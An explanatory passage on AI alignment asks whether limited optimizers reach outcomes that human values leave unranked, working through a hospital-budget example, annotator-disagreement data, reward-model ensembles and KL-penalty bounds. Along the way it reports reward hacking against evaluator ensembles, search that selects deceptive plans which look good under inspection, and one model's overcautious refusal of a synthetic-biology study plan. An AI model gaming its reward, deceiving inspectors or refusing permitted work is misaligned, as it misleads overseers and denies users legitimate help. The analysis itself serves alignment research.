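# Do real, limited AI optimizers reach outcomes that human values do not rank?

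## What a gap in human values is, and what it means to reach one

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act in line with human values. Much of its theory describes an AI system as an optimizer, a process that searches possible outcomes for one with a high score, where the score stands in for what people want. The theory often assumes that human values rank every outcome against every other, and therefore that the only difficulty is writing a score that matches this ranking.

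People's actual judgments have gaps. People rank many outcomes easily but leave others unranked, either because the considerations conflict or because nobody has ever judged anything similar. An optimizer with a numerical score doesn't stop at these gaps, because any two numbers can be compared. There are several theoretical reasons to think that an unlimited search for the highest score tends to end in one. AI systems in use search much less. They start out imitating human text, their developers often penalize them for straying from it, and training stops after a finite time. Finding out whether these limits keep a system where human judgments are plentiful requires both calculation and measurement.

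Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to propose its yearly budget. Staff can rank most of the assistant's plans. For example, a plan that drops an unused software licence and hires two night nurses is better than an otherwise identical plan that keeps the licence and doesn't hire the nurses. Other plans trade off one group of patients against another. The same two million dollars can pay for more neonatal intensive care or more hip replacements, and experienced clinicians who know all the figures may have no settled view on which is better. A very inventive assistant might also propose a health system unlike any known, such as one without hospitals, in which software adjusts everyone's body chemistry from birth and the words "patient" and "staff" no longer apply to anyone.

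### Unranked, equal and unknown

The value ordering is the relation "at least as good as" that human judgments establish over outcomes. It is a preorder, which means that every outcome is at least as good as itself, and that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked and the ordering is partial. A gap is a set of outcomes that the ordering does not rank against each other.

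Two options can be unequal even when neither is better. A standard test is to improve one of them slightly. If they were equal, the improved one would now be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's case of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two don't seem equal either. We could test the clinicians the same way, by adding a thousand dollars to the hip replacement plan and asking them again. If the plans had been equal, the extra money would decide the matter. If the clinicians are as stuck as before, their values don't rank the two plans, which is a gap.

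Philosophers often call these cases "incommensurable", but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the word covers a jumble of loosely related ideas, and some of them involve no gap. One is "trumping", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from James Griffin, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If preventing deaths trumped comfort, there would be no exchange rate between the two, but any two plans that differed in deaths would still have a clear ranking.

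An outcome can also look unranked merely because nobody has asked the person to compare it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives an example of a real gap and an example of a missing answer, with options scored on three criteria. In the first example, one rule fully describes a person's values: an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and falls short by less than two points on every criterion. This rule leaves (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) unranked, because the first option wins on only one criterion and the second loses the third criterion by two points. Asking the person more questions would not change this. In the second example, suppose we know only that a person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If equal scores on a criterion never affect a comparison, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2)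 to (3, 4, 0). We still don't know how she ranks (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2), but she may well have an answer.

An assistant that could tell these situations apart would know when to ask and when to hand the choice back. Current language models seem poor at a similar task. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested models on problems that lacked information about preferences and others that had no solution under the standard rules for combining preferences. State-of-the-art models systematically failed to separate determined cases from undetermined ones, even when they only had to verify an answer.

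### How a single score fills every gap

A partial ordering has a neat numerical form. Instead of one utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), use a whole family of them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, state the condition, where 𝒰 is the family:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in 𝒰.

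A is then better than B if at least one function also gives A a strictly higher number. There is a gap where two functions rank two outcomes in opposite orders. For example, one admissible function might give the neonatal plan 8 and the hip plan 6, while another gives them 5 and 7. Hiring the night nurses raises the number under both functions, so that plan has a place in the ranking.

Every preorder has such a family of functions, a result that *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits to Evren and Ok. To construct one, we can define, for each outcome Z, a function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as Z and 0 to everything else. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A gets a 1 wherever B does. Conversely, suppose A never gets a lower number than B. The function for Z = B gives B a 1, so it must also give A a 1, which means A is at least as good as B. McCarthy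 and colleagues study the harder question of when the functions can also respect probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. They note that doubts about completeness are as old as that theory, since its founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, called the completeness axiom "very dubious" as an idealization.

A single function can't represent these gaps, because it gives each outcome one number, and for any two outcomes either one number is higher or the two are equal. The result is a completion, a full ranking that agrees with the partial one where people have judged and fills the gaps in some way. Economists call such a score a Richter–Peleg utility, which *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) defines as a function that gives a strictly higher number to whatever is strictly better. So a score can respect every human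 judgment and still contain many rankings that no human judgment supports. Equal scores don't preserve a gap either, because they would make the thousand extra dollars decisive, and the clinicians did not find the money decisive.

Developers of AI systems routinely produce such completions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and for a language model, an action is the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by giving each of the model's attempts a numerical score and making high-scoring behaviour more probable. Sometimes the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Often it comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to give any output a number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the usual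 methods assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well, which rules out incomplete preferences from the start.

In the usual statistical model of human comparisons, the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. If people split evenly between the neonatal plan and the hip plan, the best fit is a difference of zero, so the model treats the gap as a tie. Data collection adds to the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes making people state a preference between every two alternatives without letting them answer that they can't compare the two.

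Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment from Tversky and colleagues in which people's expressed preferences depended on the form of the question. Two programmes could deal with a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year or a partial one at $250,000. When 104 people were asked to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and the researchers inferred their preferences from the answers. By that measure, only 12% preferred the full clean-up. Random variation can't easily explain such a large difference, and many later studies found similar reversals. This doesn't prove that each person had a gap there, since one of the two procedures may distort a preference that exists. But reward models trained on the two procedures would rank the programmes differently, and nobody could tell from the data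 which ranking was correct.

### Conflict, unfamiliarity and plain badness

The neonatal and hip plans form a gap from conflict. Everything about them is familiar, but people have not settled how to trade one off against the other. *The Specification Trap* (2025) builds on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. Anyone who holds this view should expect gaps from conflict to remain however long people discuss them. Someone less convinced by Berlin can still accept that the trade-offs are unsettled today, and an AI system has to work with the judgments that exist.

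The health system without hospitals falls in a gap from unfamiliarity, because people lack cases to compare it with. The utility functions in the family may all agree on every budget that anyone has judged and still disagree greatly about this system, because no human judgment constrains them there. A moral realist, who thinks that facts about value don't depend on human opinion, may object that the system is either better or worse than today's hospitals whether or not anybody can tell. That may be true, but the value ordering contains only what human judgments establish, and an optimizer has no other evidence to learn from.

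A clear violation differs from both but is easy to confuse with them. Suppose the assistant cuts waiting times by deleting long-waiting patients from the list. Almost everyone can rank that plan once they see what it does. The score was wrong, but human values already ranked the plan, so an auditor who looks closely enough can catch the error. Looking closely doesn't help with a gap. An outcome also isn't a gap just because it is new. A health system in which most people die young is a clear violation, even if it works unlike any known system.

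The opposite of a gap is a region of dense judgments, where people have judged many similar cases and agree, as they do when comparing night nurses with unused licences. The boundaries move over time, because a hospital that tries unfamiliar arrangements in small steps gathers judgments about them.

### What a strong search leaves at the top

Suppose people care about several criteria, want more of each, and agree on no trade-offs between them. Then one option beats, or dominates, another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A search that discards every dominated option is left with options that are all unranked against each other.

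Suppose n options are drawn at random and scored on two independent, continuous criteria, so that ties don't occur. If the options are ranked from best to worst on the first criterion, the option in place i is undominated exactly when it has the best value on the second criterion among the first i options. The chance of that is 1/i, so summing over all n places gives the expected number of undominated options, which is the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

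The same argument extends to three criteria. If the options are sorted from best to worst on one criterion, the option in place i is undominated when no option ahead of it dominates it on the other two, which has probability H_i/i. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) proves the general version of this recurrence. Summing these probabilities over all n places gives the expected number of undominated options, (H_n² + H_n^(2))/2, where H_n^(2) = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n².

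When there are many criteria, one option rarely dominates another. One random option beats another on all d criteria with probability 1/2^d, and n options make about n² ordered pairs, so the expected number of dominations falls to about one when d reaches 2 log₂ n, or roughly 2.885 times the natural logarithm of n. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove this threshold in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. They also note that the shape of each criterion's distribution makes no difference when the criteria are independent and continuous.

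| Options searched | Undominated, two criteria | Undominated, three criteria | Criteria at which about one dominated option is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 104 | 40 |

So going from a hundred budgets to a million raises the expected number of undominated ones from 14 to 104 under three criteria, even though their share of all the options falls from a seventh to about one in ten thousand. If the score is a weighted sum of the criteria with positive weights, the highest-scoring option is always undominated, and the weights determine which undominated option that is. We should therefore expect strong search over several criteria to lead to gaps from conflict among the top options.

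The numbers depend on assumptions that a real hospital breaks, and this can leave either more or fewer undominated plans. People agree on some trade-offs. For example, nobody would close the maternity ward to take a minute off the average wait. Each agreed limit removes functions from the family and shrinks the undominated set, and if people agreed on exact weights, a single best plan would remain. The number of undominated plans also depends on how the criteria are correlated. Good management tends to improve several criteria at once, which leaves fewer undominated plans, while a fixed budget makes departments compete for money, which leaves more. If two departments split a fixed sum and each of two criteria rises with a different department's share, no split dominates any other.

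The count also gives no reason to expect search to reach unfamiliar outcomes. All n options come from the same distribution, so if it contains only ordinary budgets, the best of a million is still an ordinary budget.

### How search can leave familiar ground

One such argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into several mechanisms. The relevant one is extremal Goodhart, in which the world may be very different where a stand-in measure takes extreme values than it was where people saw the measure track the goal. The measure can fail there because it was a simplification that fitted only the observed range, or because it was right for that range but a different process operates beyond it. Their example is wind speed, whose relation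 to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. An analyst with perfect data from below that layer would still get the wind above it wrong.

Selecting for a high score pushes towards extreme outcomes, where nobody has checked the score. If a hospital has only seen average stays of between four and seven days, there is no evidence that a score rewarding shorter stays is still a good guide at an average of twenty minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the true goal has a numerical value everywhere, so they describe the failure as a mismatch between the score and the goal. But in a gap from unfamiliarity, there may be no human ranking for the score to mismatch.

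A related thought experiment from AI safety, "siren worlds", involves a search through all possible future worlds for the one that best passes human inspection. A future world is far more complicated than any inspection of it, however clever, so some worlds will look irresistible while hiding something terrible. Others, called "marketing worlds", will be superb at seeming good but of unknown quality otherwise. A wide enough search will find such worlds without anyone designing them, and will select them over worlds that are merely good because they score higher.

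Critics have replied that this shows only that a top-scoring world could be bad. To show that a high-scoring world is less likely to be good than a random acceptable one, the argument needs some tension between looking good and being good, for instance because effort spent on one is not available for the other. Its claim about the size of the search is better supported. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in ten thousand is good and one in a billion is deceptive and scores even higher. A search through a hundred thousand plans will find about ten good ones and has a one in ten thousand chance of including a deceptive one. A search through ten billion will find about ten deceptive plans and choose one of them. Under these assumptions, a moderate search is safer and still useful.

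*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a precise model of the tension. The state of the world has L attributes that a human cares about, and the human's utility is continuous and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot's score depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that score as far as it can. The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any remaining amount could be traded for a little more of an attribute that is included in the score.

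That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the exact condition for disaster. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. If so, and if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimization lowers utility without limit. The converse also holds. The compactness condition is met, for example, when further units of each attribute matter less and less relative to the resources they require and a few technical assumptions hold.

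Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The highest total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Suppose a feed starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. If the system then optimizes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, those two end at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The total may well rise before it falls, so early results would look encouraging.

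Two features of the theorem limit what it implies about gaps. First, the human in the model has a complete utility function, so the bad outcomes are clear violations that people would rank low if they looked. Concluding that the robot reaches a gap from unfamiliarity requires the further assumption that extreme attribute values produce a world people have no experience of judging, which is plausible but not part of the theorem. Second, the robot optimizes completely, however long that takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result changes when something restrains it. If the robot holds the omitted attributes at their starting values, and the score matches human utility with those values fixed, gains in score are gains in utility. If a human can revise the score often enough, and the robot is slow and doesn't waste resources, each step can be an improvement.

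### The test, and four limits to check

A hospital can't avoid unranked outcomes, because it has to spend its money somehow and any budget favours some patients over others. A system reaches a gap when something other than human judgment settles its choice among these outcomes. An assistant reaches one if it submits the hip plan rather than the neonatal plan because its reward model happens to score longer lists of procedures slightly higher. It doesn't reach one if it gives the board both plans with their costs and lets the board decide. People may not notice when a system fills a gap, since either plan is defensible. But if it fills the same gap the same way in a thousand hospitals, it has set a policy on which patients come first without anyone having decided on it.

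Imitation is a harder case. Suppose the assistant favours hip replacements because most of the budgets in its training data did. Human judgment has settled the question if those budgets reflect agreement among people who weighed it, but not if they only reflect which departments wrote more documents.

The arguments above all rely on strong or complete optimization, but real systems are limited in four ways. First, their search is limited. An assistant might draft only sixteen budgets and submit the highest-scoring one. Second, many developers add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, the model from which training started. This resembles the restraint on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, but it keeps behaviour near its starting point while leaving the omitted attributes of the world free to change.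 Third, the reference policy learned from human text, and this imitation prior makes plans that people would write far more probable than plans that nobody would. Fourth, training is finite, so a policy may stop well short of the highest score that its reward model could give.

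## Locating the outcomes that human judgment does not rank

Whether any of these limits protects the hospital depends on where its assistant could reach an outcome that human judgment does not rank. An assessor can look for these gaps where people who rate a model's outputs disagree, where the model's written rules conflict, and where an output appears unlike anything people have rated. All three kinds of evidence miss some gaps and flag some things that aren't gaps.

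### When annotators disagree

Reward models learn from annotators, people who compare pairs of outputs. Developers usually reduce several annotators' answers to a majority vote, which hides any disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual answers in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw only a tie or a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of the pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The first published version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, so anyone who searched it for gaps in the human ranking would have missed many of them.

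The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to work out the causes, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
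| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Most of this does not reflect a deep conflict of values. A user who wants a short answer can say so, and a request stops being ambiguous once the user explains it. Disagreements about refusals look more like gaps caused by conflicting values, because they involve a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. They are much more common in MultiPref, perhaps because it includes prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. An assessor should therefore sample the requests that the system will receive.

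Whether differing tastes amount to a gap depends on whose judgments count. Suppose each member of the hospital board has a full ranking of budgets, but the rankings differ. The ordering they all share then leaves some pairs of budgets unranked. This is a gap for an assistant that serves the whole board, but an assistant that serves one member could just learn that member's ranking.

The data also look the same whether people are making random errors, have different tastes or can't compare the options at all. Suppose 100 clinicians each compare the neonatal plan with the hip plan once, and 60 choose the neonatal plan. All 100 may slightly prefer the neonatal plan, and 40 may have chosen the hip plan by mistake. Or 60 may firmly prefer the neonatal plan and 40 the hip plan. Or none may have a settled way of weighing the two plans, and each may have chosen based on what seemed more important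 that day.

### The missing answer "I can't compare these"

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* works out mathematically what happens when someone with no settled trade-off has to choose. The person has two utility functions. When forced to choose, she adds them together with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, but w varies from one occasion to the next around an average t. The larger a parameter s is, the less w varies. The probability that she chooses x over y is then approximately

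P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y under the two functions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the utilities given earlier for the neonatal and hip plans, d₁ = 8 − 6 = 2 and d₂ = 5 − 7 = −2. If s is 100 and the average weight on the first function is 0.513, a clinician chooses the neonatal plan about 60% of the time.

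A standard model of random error has the same form, except that a constant replaces the denominator. An AI system trained only on forced choices can therefore mistake a rational person who does not rank some outcomes for someone who ranks them all but makes random errors.

The denominator offers a way to tell them apart. It is large when the two functions rank the options in opposite orders and zero when they give the same difference between the options. A clinician who wavers between the neonatal and hip plans should therefore reliably choose the hip plan with an extra thousand dollars over the same plan without it. If her wavering came from a constant level of random error, she would often get the second comparison wrong, because the difference is so small. An assessor can test this by asking each clinician both questions on several occasions.

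| What lies behind the split | Neonatal or hip plan? | Hip plan with or without an extra $1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in a near tie | Often switches | Often chooses the worse plan |
| Firm tastes that differ between people | Keeps to one answer | Chooses the better plan |
| No settled trade-off | Often switches | Chooses the better plan |

This test isn't conclusive. Two very different plans are harder to compare than two nearly identical ones, so ordinary error might also be larger for the neonatal and hip plans. The paper also notes that people often choose in two stages, first discarding options that are clearly worse, then applying a secondary rule. A clinician who always favours the younger patients when she can't rank two plans will never switch, so she will seem to have a firm preference. A test can show that she doesn't rank the plans only if it lets her answer that she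 can't compare them.

The paper argues that an AI system also has less reason to consult people if they can't answer that two options are incomparable. It models a game in which an assistant can carry out a proposal, do nothing or defer to a human. If the assistant is certain of her values and thinks that her choices contain random errors, deferring is never its best move, since she might choose the worse option by mistake. Even a rational person appears to make such errors when forced to choose between incomparable options. If she is rational and can say that the options are incomparable, neither other move is better than deferring. But if she does make errors and the assistant is certain of her values, another move is still better. Letting people report incomparability therefore doesn't remove the need for an assistant that is uncertain about human values.

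Learning from such labels seems technically feasible. In one example, a simulated person with two utility functions kept both options whenever the functions disagreed. From 100 of these choices among 60 options, a statistical model recovered both functions, except for differences of scale that don't affect her choices. The paper doesn't report a test with people, who might answer "can't compare" because they are tired or can't see a difference. MultiPref's annotators could call a pair a tie, but that label doesn't distinguish equal options from incomparable ones. Even with better answer choices, an assessor would need to follow up with the thousand-dollar question.

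Without such labels, a reward model can strongly favour one response where people are most divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average difference was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most saw a tie. Where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, it was 1.34, closer to the average for agreement than to the average for ties.

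### Stress-testing the written rules

Some developers also publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Its principles can contradict each other or fail to cover a case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values, along with variants in which the user strongly favoured one of them. One user, for example, wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

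Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus, itself one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers scored all twelve responses on these scales and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, taking the larger of the figures for the two values. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000, or about 23%.

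These rates don't show how often ordinary users meet a conflict, because the researchers designed the requests to produce one. Models can also disagree without any gap. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to give a study plan for synthetic biology because of an overcautious safety filter, and most people would call that refusal a mistake.

To see how disagreement between models relates to the rules, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models judged compliance by majority vote. One of these judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five being checked. All five models failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Within the strong-disagreement scenarios, the rate rose from 0.7% in the band with the least disagreement to 9.7% in the band with the most.

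When very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. One request in the study was for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering broke the safety principles, while refusing broke the principle of assuming the best intentions. Other failures depended on the meaning of a disputed word such as "objective". The 5.1% rate of joint failure doesn't separate contradictions in the rules from vague wording or mistakes by the models, so it is only a rough indication of how often the rules are at fault.

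If the rules don't cover a case, every answer can pass. This happened in 17.9% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. A compliance check only sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it doesn't rank the acceptable ones. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models declined to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected while others offered nothing. Most people would prefer the more helpful refusals, so human values rank these answers even though the specification doesn't.

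A search for disagreement also misses cases where all the models behave the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the specification includes the principle that no topic is off limits. Models with similar training can agree where the rules conflict, so their agreement isn't evidence of dense judgments.

The results also depend heavily on the judges, since any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. If a single judge can fail a response, the share of highest-band scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The hospital could run a similar test on its own written priorities, such as protecting the most vulnerable patients and shortening waiting lists. It should have clinicians read the cases the test flags, because a panel of models can't establish what clinicians would accept.

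### How far an outcome is from anything people have judged

Few people have formed any view of the health system without hospitals, so an assessor can learn little about it from conflicting answers. To find gaps caused by unfamiliarity, the assessor needs a sign that the available judgments no longer determine the score. One possible sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same purpose.

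Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. They pretrained five models from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each five times on the same human judgments. On new comparisons of a familiar kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on a summarization task, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved the outputs away from where they started. Growing disagreement among reward models can therefore be a warning that human comparisons no longer determine the score.

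Agreement among the members of an ensemble is much weaker evidence. After an assistant was trained with an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparison data. Optimizing summaries against an ensemble doubled their length. The members of each ensemble shared these biases, so averaging their scores didn't remove them. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but underestimate it far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Annotators for HelpSteer2 disagreed most often about length and format, so reward models can give consistent scores even to features that people disagree about.

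*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure when several language models together scored answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training, even as the combined reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't detect such errors. Suppose each of J evaluators makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is independent for each. Then

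variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

The shared error appears only in the first formula. If four evaluators have a shared error with a variance of 0.9 and individual errors each with a variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.075, but the error in their average score has a variance of 0.925. If they had no shared error and individual errors each with a variance of 1, their disagreement would be ten times as large, at 0.75, but the error in their average score would have a variance of only 0.25.

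No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error, because adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that an outside measure of quality is necessary unless we make further assumptions. Clinicians can provide that measure for a familiar budget, but not when the gap comes from unfamiliarity. In that case, human judgments may not define the "true quality" in the formula.

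In tests with small models, Afrin and Shihab found that four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors that all the evaluators share. Using a model as the reference is especially doubtful where there is no right answer to check. Two such models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

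The hospital's assessor could use an ensemble to flag suspect plans, but shouldn't clear a plan just because the reward models agree. Comparing the plan directly with past budgets would also help, since it would flag a plan that relies on average stays of twenty minutes, however confidently the models score it. A simple check of ranges can still miss a plan that combines ordinary figures in an unheard-of way. The assessor can also ask clinicians which past cases they would compare the plan with. If they can't name any, or all name different ones, few existing judgments apply to it.

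### Which gaps a system reaches without a strong search

The diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were answers to open-ended requests, mostly from real users, and nobody searched for answers that would divide people. Gaps in ranking caused by conflict therefore arise in ordinary use. An assistant that drafts one budget has to divide money between newborns and people who need new hips. Limiting it to one draft doesn't remove that conflict, and keeping it close to its reference policy mostly preserves the trade-off that policy makes.

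A gap from unfamiliarity is different because the assistant first has to come up with a plan that people have no experience judging. Unless a user asks for such a plan, whether the assistant finds one depends on how far search and training can take it from ordinary budgets. This is the only kind of gap that limits on optimization can be expected to protect against.

### Are gaps rare, or can people settle them?

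Some alignment researchers doubt that gaps in human values deserve much attention. They expect hard cases to be rare, to matter little, or to be ones an AI system can refer back to people. A good human assistant facing an unfamiliar choice describes the options and their consequences to her employer and asks which he prefers. If his answer would depend on the order of the questions, she can ask how he would like to decide. If that doesn't help, she can choose at random, and if there is no time to ask, she can make her best guess. On this view, an AI system needs to understand people well enough to do the same, but it doesn't need a complete account of their values.

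The annotation data contradict the claim that gaps from conflict are rare, at least if differing tastes count. The claim that these gaps matter little has more support, since many of the disagreements are about whether an answer is too long, but it clearly doesn't hold for hospital budgets. It is plausible that gaps from unfamiliarity are rare, but these studies can't confirm it because they mostly used ordinary kinds of requests.

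When conflicting values leave outcomes unranked, handing the choice back to the board is a good response, because its decision settles the matter even if nobody had a preference beforehand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something similar for different reasons. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and hold a general-purpose assistant to the standards of a good assistant.

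However, the assistant would first have to notice the gap, and current reward models are little help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small difference in scores could identify pairs of responses on which preferences diverge strongly. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reward models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a range of scores for each response got 0.55 to 0.65, but would still miss many gaps or raise many false alarms.

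Automatic evaluation can also discourage a model from asking for clarification. When a request was ambiguous, a language model acting as judge gave responses that asked for clarification an average of 6.94 out of 10, and responses that covered several readings an average of 8.48. The most divisive prompts in one benchmark included six ambiguous ones where a model had asked for clarification, and it lost five of those comparisons. Training on such scores would make a model less likely to ask. An assistant that lays out both budgets for the board would probably score better, since this is closer to covering several readings than to only asking a question.

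Deferring works less well for the health system without hospitals. The board could vote on it, but its members would have almost no relevant experience, and their answer might depend on the wording of the question, as it did with the polluted beach. It would be better to defer by asking permission for a small, reversible trial, which would give people something to judge.

An assistant also can't ask the board about every conflict. If it makes thousands of small spending decisions a year and a quarter of them involve a conflict, the board won't have time to discuss them all. The board could instead decide in advance how to weigh neonatal care against hip replacements, and have the assistant apply that decision until the board changes it. The score would still rank options that human judgment had left unranked, but it would rank them in a way the board had chosen.

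## Calculating how far a limited search can move from the pretrained model

Suppose the reference policy, the model from which search or training starts, would write the plan for a health system without hospitals once in a billion budgets. Whether the hospital ever receives that plan depends on how much a limited search can raise the plan's probability. We can calculate this for several common limits.

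### What a KL penalty permits

The KL divergence of a trained policy π from the reference policy π₀ is

KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average, over the outputs that π writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each one has become. If every output that π writes has become ten times more probable, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

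Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty doesn't rule out anything the reference policy could write, because a high enough reward can make up for a low probability, however small. If every ordinary budget scores 0 and the plan without hospitals scores r, the odds of the plan against all the ordinary budgets together are 10⁻⁹ · exp(r/β). The odds are even when r = β · ln(10⁹), or about 20.7β, and another 4.6β makes them 99 to one. With β at 0.05, a lead of only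 about one point is enough for even odds.

If no two scores differ by more than R, the formula also guarantees that no output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as probable as before. With R at 5 points and β at 1, that factor is about 148, so the plan would remain very rare. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee gives no protection.

Some developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. To find out what a fixed budget permits, we can sort all outputs into two groups: those in some event, such as "the plan has no hospitals", and the rest. Let p be the event's probability under the reference policy and s its probability under the trained one. Then

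s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

The two sides are equal if training multiplies the probability of every output in a group by the same factor. For p = 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 10 nats, s can rise to about 0.52, where the first term is about 10.35 and the second about −0.35. So a policy could stay within 10 nats of the reference policy and still submit the plan without hospitals more than half the time.

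### Best-of-n and quantilizers

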